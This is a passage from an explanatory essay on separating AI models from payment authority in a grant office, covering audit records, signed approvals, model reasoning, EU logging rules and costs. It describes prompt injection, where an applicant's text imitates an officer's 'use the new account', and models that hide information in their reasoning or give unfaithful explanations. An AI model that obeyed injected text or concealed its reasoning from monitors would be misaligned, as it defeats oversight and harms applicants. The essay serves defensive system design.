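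The enforcement point should release a payment only after the recorder confirms that it has stored the authorisation, so that nobody can switch the recorder off unnoticed. Corrections should never replace old entries. An officer who finds a misread savings figure adds the correct figure in a new entry that refers to the original, so the tribunal can see both figures and who made the change.

The system must not be able to forge a person's approval. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) proposes a two-part record for cases where an agent has stopped and a person must decide whether it may continue. The system writes the evidence, and a named person writes the decision, its scope and the reason for it. That person signs both parts with a private key that the system doesn't have. The system therefore can't create an approval itself, and neither side can change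 its part later without invalidating the signature.

In Fernandez's tests, the verification software caught all nine kinds of forgery and tampering tried on 200 signed records. An officer can still approve a bad award, and anyone who steals the officer's key can sign as the officer. Requiring signatures from two people makes both harder. The signature also doesn't show that the officer read the evidence, only that the evidence was part of what they signed.

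### Jing's ledger tests

None of these protections helps if an entry never reaches the record. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing reports several defects, including a ledger that lost entries when several programs wrote to it at once. It lost 9.7% of entries with two programs, 21.9% with four and 31.3% with eight. Another 12 lines were damaged.

Jing fixed the fault by letting only one program write at a time, writing each entry in a single operation and waiting until the disk had stored it. After that, the ledger lost nothing in five runs at each level tested, with up to eight programs trying to write at once. Each write took about 4.5 times as long. A grant office should accept the delay, since a slightly slower payment does much less harm than a missing approval.

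An office could easily miss this fault, because the record was complete when Jing ran the benchmark one case at a time. The software that read the ledger also skipped damaged lines without a warning, so a separate check has to count them. The office should also compare its receipts with the bank's list of payments, because the ledger alone can't show that a payment has no receipt.

Searching also slowed down as the ledger grew. Jing estimates that a system making a few hundred decisions a day would reach 50,000 entries within a month or two. At that size, finding the oldest entry took 676 milliseconds, which an improved search cut to 228. Finding a recent entry took less than one millisecond. The delay might matter to an enforcement point that looks up an old approval before each payment, but it won't matter to a tribunal.

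### Replaying and rerunning

The policy engine is deterministic, so when the tribunal reruns it with the same rule version and the recorded facts, it should return the same refusal. If it doesn't, either the record is incomplete or the software has changed. The office therefore has to keep every old version of the rule code and the validator in working order. It also has to record anything the engine looked up elsewhere, such as the date or the status of a registration, because these may have changed by the time of the appeal.

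A matching replay shows only that the engine worked as recorded. The tribunal learns more by changing one input, such as the edition, and seeing whether the verdict changes.

Asking the model to read the bank statement again is a rerun, and the answer may differ. The models in Jing's study often contradicted themselves on the same case, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimise randomness. The provider may also have changed or withdrawn the model since April. The record therefore needs the model's original output as well as its prompt. If the model wrote 16,400 in April and writes 15,400 in June, the June answer doesn't prove the April entry false. Comparing the April entry with the statement shows which figure is correct, without a model.

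### What a model's explanation is evidence of

Many models write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. That text belongs in the record if the provider releases it, but only as evidence of what the model wrote, because it might not describe how the model reached its answer.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three ways the two can differ, each of which needs its own test:

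| How the reasoning misleads | How researchers test for it |
|---|---|
| The model already has an answer and writes reasons to fit | Add a hint that changes the answer, then see whether the reasoning mentions it |
| The model needs the written steps to compute, but the words don't describe the computation | Change or remove steps and see whether performance falls as expected |
| The model hides information in its choice of words | Reword the reasoning without changing its meaning and see whether performance falls |

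They found that no leading developer reports a full set of these tests. Newer models are not consistently better. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and that the model could do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind also called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, but still found its reasoning legible and informative. Anthropic keeps finding some unfaithful reasoning in its own tests, but less of it in its more powerful models.

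Studies of somewhat older models found large differences in how much the reasoning steps mattered to the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested individual steps in 16 models. For general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of steps were necessary, compared with 54% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on mathematics. An unnecessary step can still be true, and the test questions were easy enough that a model might not need to write anything down.

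The evidence on hints is more worrying for a grant office. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which irrelevant features of the prompt, such as an answer credited to an authority figure, swayed models that never mentioned them. A caseworker's note saying "I doubt this claim" could influence how a model reads a letter about a disability, even if the model cites only the letter in its explanation. In another study it describes, three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but only one kind of hint was tested.

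The reasons in the refusal letter should therefore come from the policy engine. In the system built by Simpson and colleagues, each verdict includes the conditions that decided it, the rule behind each condition and a quotation from the legal text. The refused applicant's verdict would include the 15,000 limit quoted from edition 7, which the tribunal needs to see. If the model that drafted the rule code left out a citation, the software looks for the passage closest in meaning. The record should mark such a citation as a guess.

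### The AI Act's logging duty

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). For systems that assess benefit claims, the duty starts in December 2027.

The article sets minimum log fields only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the period of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. It sets none for benefits, so an office could keep logs that satisfy a loose reading of the law but omit the validity dates that expose the outdated rule.

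*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that recording inputs, outputs and model versions is not enough when people and AI share the work, because many failures come from unclear roles or oversight that nobody exercised. This is an interpretation of the law, not a ruling, but it fits the grant case. An entry reading "approved by officer" doesn't show whether the officer opened the bank statement, which a tribunal would want to know when assessing whether human involvement was meaningful.

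Providers and the organisations that use their systems must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 19* and the European Commission's *Article 26*. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change that period. Six months could be too short for the grant office. If it deleted its April logs in October and discovered the outdated rule in December, it could no longer use them to find the people it had wrongly refused. It should keep the record at least until the last date an applicant can appeal, and set that period before the first case arrives.

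## What does separation cost, and will better models make it unnecessary?

Separation means somebody has to keep old rule code running for appeals, repair the connection to the disability register when its format changes, and handle cases the software can't settle. These and its other drawbacks fall into four groups.

| Cost | Grant case | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | An award of 400 waits two days for a signature | Too few officers for the number of files |
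| False denials | The validator rejects a genuine payslip with an unusual layout | Checks that are stricter than the grant rules |
| Upkeep | The bank redesigns its statements and the software can no longer find the balance | More rules, more data sources, more changes of model |
| Exceptions | An officer works out which of two register entries is right | Harder cases, or software that hands them over without the evidence |

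Software causes little of the delay. Bhattarai and Vu set a target of 50 milliseconds for their gate and 25 more for tracking where information may flow, whereas a language model takes seconds and an officer may take days. False denials vary more. In Jing's benchmark, the sandbox refused 11% of ordinary tasks and the gate refused none.

The upkeep of separate components is easy to leave out of a budget. *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* (leehanchung, 2026) includes action gates, lists of allowed actions, approval tiers and verifiers among the parts that developers build around a model. Each needs maintenance, and a new model adds to the work even if the rules stay the same, because the office has to measure the reliability of every layer again (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026, *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*).

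### The residual-work account

Canale offers a way to add up the human part of these costs. The account compares the hours people work before and after automation, for the same number of cases:

Before: L_H = λh₀ + B_H

After: L_A = λ[q·h_E + (1 − q)·h_R + h_W] + B_A

- L_H and L_A are the total human hours per month before and after.
- λ is the number of cases per month.
- h₀ is the average time a person spent on a case before automation.
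- q is the share of cases that the software passes to a person as exceptions.
- h_E is the time a person spends on each exception.
- h_R is the time a person still spends on each ordinary case, for example on a required signature or a sampled audit.
- h_W is the extra time for corrections, averaged over all cases.
- B_H and B_A are the monthly hours of upkeep before and after.

Everyone's hours count, so if officers save an hour but a supplier spends an hour preparing the files, no time has been saved. The cost of building the system is separate.

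Canale illustrates the account with invented figures for a team that reviews two kinds of software project: "Integrate" projects, which connect existing systems, and "Build" projects, which create new ones.

| | Integrate | Build |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews per month | 5 | 95 |
| Hours per review before | 24 | 24 |
| Share passed to a person | 60% | 14% |
| Hours per exception | 33.6 | 38.4 |
| Hours per ordinary review | 2.4 | 2.4 |
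| Hours of correction per review | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Upkeep per month | 66 | 66 |
| **Total hours before** | **120** | **2,280** |
| **Total hours after** | **174.1** | **820.3** |

Integrate now takes 5 × (0.6 × 33.6 + 0.4 × 2.4 + 0.5) + 66 = 174.1 hours. The reviews take 108 hours instead of 120, but the 66 hours of upkeep add 13 hours per review. On the Build route, the same 66 hours add only 0.7 hours per review. The team's total drops from 2,400 hours to 994, so a manager who saw only the total would miss that Integrate takes more time than before.

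Integrate would break even at about 28 reviews a month, or if upkeep took about 12 hours. Even at 95 reviews a month, it would need 93% of the original hours because so many cases go to a person.

Software can also take over most cases and still leave people with more work than expected, because the cases it passes on are usually the difficult ones. If a fifth of the cases used to take twice the average time, they accounted for 40% of the work. If each now takes 50% longer, perhaps because the officer has to reconstruct what the software did, they take up 60% of the original total hours.

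Canale's larger example, also invented, starts with 140 full-time posts and software that handles about 77% of the cases. Under the most favourable assumptions, the remaining work needs 43.5 posts. With the same share of cases automated, it needs 168.9 posts, more than the original 140, if exceptions take 50% longer, ordinary cases still take 35% of the original average time, corrections take two hours per case, and each of the nine groups of cases needs 240 hours of upkeep a month.

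A grant office that handles 1,000 applications a month, at an average of half an hour each, spends 500 hours on them. Suppose that after automation the hardest 200, which used to take an hour each, take 90 minutes, and the other 800 each get a five-minute look. The total is then 367 hours, so the office saves time only if upkeep and corrections take less than 133 hours a month. An office with 200 applications a month and the same proportions has only 27 hours to spare, and a single change to the bank's statement format could use them up.

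These hours are for automation as a whole. An office that let one model handle everything would also have exceptions and corrections. Separation adds upkeep and may send more cases to a person, but it should reduce the time spent repairing wrong decisions. If a share p of all cases ends in a wrong decision that takes h_C hours to correct, repairs add an average of p × h_C hours per case. A wrong refusal that nobody discovers adds no hours, so counting only hours makes a system without checks look better than it is. Canale therefore treats quality as a separate condition that no saving in hours can offset.

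Model fees matter much less than people's time. Canale's original runs cost about $87 for 5,094 scored reviews, or less than two cents each, not counting development and human review.

### Can a model learn to tell commands from data?

If the layers exist only because models make mistakes, an office should expect to remove them as models improve. Bhattarai and Vu argue that one boundary has to stay however good the model becomes. Their theorem has two premises:

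1. Trusted instructions and untrusted content reach the model in a single stream of text.
2. The system decides which parts are commands by looking only at the content and the model's own processing of it. No trusted component outside the model verifies where each part came from.

According to the theorem, if a model learns to separate instructions from untrusted content under these conditions, outsiders can write text that has a nonzero chance of making it treat untrusted content as an instruction. The same applies to a second model that guards the first while reading the same stream.

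The proof is a sketch. Its idea is that if the model would obey "use the new account" from an officer, and can recognise the officer only by the text, an applicant can imitate that text. Better training makes the imitation harder, but it cannot establish who wrote the text. Databases had the same problem when attackers typed commands into forms, and the lasting solution was to send commands and form entries through separate channels.

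Both premises describe a common design that developers can change. They could mark each passage's origin with a signal that uploaded text cannot reproduce, and have trusted software verify the mark. The theorem would then no longer apply, but the model's response to the mark would still depend on training. Because the model might sometimes ignore the mark, the guarantee would have to come from software that blocks the action.

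An attack success rate above zero can be large or very small. If an attack works 5% of the time, 20 independent attempts give the attacker a 64% chance of at least one success. If it works once in a million attempts, 10,000 attempts give about a 1% chance. An attacker who learns from failures, or who can test the attack on a private copy of the model, will do better than this. But for a payment capped at 400, a one-in-a-million risk might be acceptable.

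A deterministic gate can contain mistakes too, but nothing an applicant writes can make it override its rules. The theorem is therefore a good reason not to let a model that reads applicants' documents authorise payments. It doesn't support adding a separate rule engine, or any gate in a system that outsiders cannot reach.

### Do decisions need at least three stages?

Bensalem and colleagues reach a broader conclusion by considering when information becomes available. In their example, a caregiver tells a care-home robot to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18, check that the residents are drinking enough, bring water if needed, and leave them alone during rest periods.

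Before the robot moves, software can check whether the plan respects the caregiver's permissions and the home's rules. Whether room 15 is open depends on what the sensors show on the day, and in the example a clinical procedure has closed it. Whether the robot bumps into somebody depends on how it moves once it is under way. From this, Bensalem and colleagues derive three requirements:

- **Permission:** the system must certify that the plan is allowed before execution, using only information available before it observes the world.
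- **Circumstances:** it must certify that conditions are suitable after observing them.
- **Movement:** it must enforce safe motion while the motion takes place.

They conclude that a design with fewer than three independently certified stages must either break one of these requirements or "implicitly reconstruct" the three stages inside a single component.

One very capable model could check the plan, look at the corridor and then watch the arm. Bensalem and colleagues would call this a three-layer system with hidden boundaries. The argument therefore shows that some checks have to wait for information, but not that different components must carry them out. The case for different components depends on the word "independently". If each stage works with probability 0.99, the probability that all three work is at least 0.97, even if their failures are related. An office can use this calculation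 only if it can test each stage, which is hard when all three are inside one model.

The premises also fit a robot better than a grant. The office can't decide whether an award is allowed until it knows the applicant's savings. Before then, it can check only that the proposed action is one the system may take. A payment can't be corrected partway through, as a robot's movement can, although the office can compare the receipt with the authorisation afterwards. Checking at different times still makes sense, for instance because bank details can change after the officer has signed. But the number three comes from the robot case and is not evidence for separating six functions.

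Bensalem and colleagues leave open whether learned safety could replace the structure, but they think it unlikely because institutions need something they can certify.

### The case against fixed layers

Many developers have seen structures they built become obsolete. They often cite "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods using more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Traversal's *The Bitter Lesson for Agent Harnesses* applies this argument to harnesses, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and limits. The company argues that developers who design a harness like ordinary software usually get it wrong.

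There is evidence that better models need simpler harnesses. Raykar (2025) reports that the instructions for OpenAI's coding tool Codex CLI shrank from about 300 lines to about 100 when a newer model arrived. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* advises developers to ask what they can stop doing, because a harness contains assumptions about what the model can't do alone. An earlier Anthropic harness divided long programming jobs into sprints, which the company's engineers removed once Opus 4.6 could work for longer without them. The blogger dyb complains of having to update a personal harness by hand each time the models improve.

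Some of the gains from separation will probably disappear as models improve. With the small model Granite 4 Micro, Sun's scheduling assistant completed every request that lacked four details when a fixed rule decided whether to ask a question. It completed only 10% when a single prompt left that decision to the model. A strong model would probably ask without the rule. From one version to the next, Claude Opus went from seven errors to none on the invented spacecraft law, which was designed to show why a rule engine is needed.

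Rigid checks also reject good work. In DGF-Bench, DeepSeek supported some procurement findings with entries from data files, and 26 of these failed the evidence check. In 25 of the 26, the model had quoted a real row that it had read. The check rejected them because they named the wrong kind of source, and it did not test the quoted content.

The problem of false rejections gets worse as models improve. For example, a validator might catch 80% of wrong values and mistakenly reject 1% of correct ones. If the model gets 100 of 1,000 values wrong, the validator rejects 89 values, 80 of which are wrong. If the model gets only one value wrong, the validator rejects about 11, and on average fewer than one of those is wrong. The office then does more than 12 unnecessary reviews for each error it catches, which takes about two hours at ten minutes each. That may be worthwhile for a payment of 40,000,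 but hardly for a typing error in a reminder letter. Bhattarai and Vu consider it acceptable to block legitimate actions occasionally, but they had scientific work in mind, and someone who needs a payment to cover this month's rent may not find it acceptable.

So the objection succeeds against layers that help the model perform, but it is weaker against layers that limit what the model may do. The newsletter Latent Space makes this distinction when it lists the context, tools and memory that a harness provides separately from its permissions and guardrails. A better model needs less help with planning, but the office still has to specify which accounts it may pay. Raykar doesn't want to abolish checks either. In the newer style of design Raykar describes, developers give the model an environment in which it can verify its own work.

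### Better models can build better gates

Better models may also make deterministic layers cheaper. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected this to happen with formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program has a stated property. This is another propose-and-verify loop, in which the model writes the proof and a small, trusted program checks it, so the result doesn't depend on trusting the model.

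Less than a year later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude, working with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Such proofs used to take years of expert effort, and Smith (2026) notes in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that this made them too expensive for almost everyone.

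According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs and inputs under 64 megabytes. They show that these programs exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Most office servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. This is already becoming less of an obstacle, since Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) describes a proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86.

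For the grant office, the enforcement point is a promising candidate for proof because it is small and its task is easy to state. The guarantee for a command gate holds only if developers have implemented the authorisation function correctly, and until now they could usually offer only tests as evidence. A proof could show that no input makes the program release a payment without a matching authorisation. This is an extrapolation from the 123 libraries, because a program can be free of crashes and still pay the wrong person.

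Someone still has to state the task correctly. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes writing the specification and modelling the system. They work for a verification company, so the argument suits their business, but it is right. If the specification contains the wrong savings limit, a flawless proof will confirm that the program applies the wrong limit. A proof about one program also cannot show that the office has no forgotten page for uploading payments. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the method but warns that verified systems can still have bugs.

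Cheaper construction also changes the amount of residual work. If models could cut the human upkeep of connectors and rule tests from 66 hours a month to 10, Canale's Integrate route would need 118 hours, slightly less than the original 120. Small offices, which can least afford separation now, would benefit most.

### What accuracy cannot supply

| Part of the system | Could a more accurate model replace it? |
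|---|---|
| Detailed prompts and fixed working steps | Yes, and developers are already removing them |
| A second model that rereads the same scan | Yes, once the first model's errors are rare enough |
| A rule engine for clear rules | Yes for correct answers, but a model update could still change them without notice |
| The bank's confirmation of a balance | No, because the applicant's file doesn't contain this information |
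| An enforcement point | Not if outsiders can influence what the model reads and the office needs a guarantee |
| An officer's signature or an institution's waiver | No, because a mandate gives them their force |
| An independent audit record | No, because an applicant needs evidence that the system under challenge did not write |

DGF-Bench shows that a model can reach correct decisions and still request approvals that the rules don't allow. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the correct decision in every scored review, yet the enforcement software rejected 466 of its 864 requests for conditional approval. In one project, one request left out an open problem and another included a problem that nobody was allowed to waive. DeepSeek made more wrong decisions but had only 14 of 216 requests rejected. Gemini's final decisions were right partly because the software controlled what it could approve.

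If error rates were low, the institution could reasonably widen the system's mandate, for example by letting it make awards of up to 400 without a signature. Applicants would still need a way to contest refusals, because even if the system is right in 9,999 cases out of 10,000, a refused applicant cannot tell whether theirs is the one it got wrong. Better models would mean fewer successful appeals, so the office could manage with fewer people to hear them.

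The office can test whether a check is still worth keeping by letting it record objections without blocking anything, on a sample of small awards that other controls still cover. If an officer reviews each objection and finds after several months that nearly all were mistaken, the developer can remove the check. The same trial cannot settle whether awards above 300 need a signature, because that threshold also reflects how much public money the institution is willing to let software spend.
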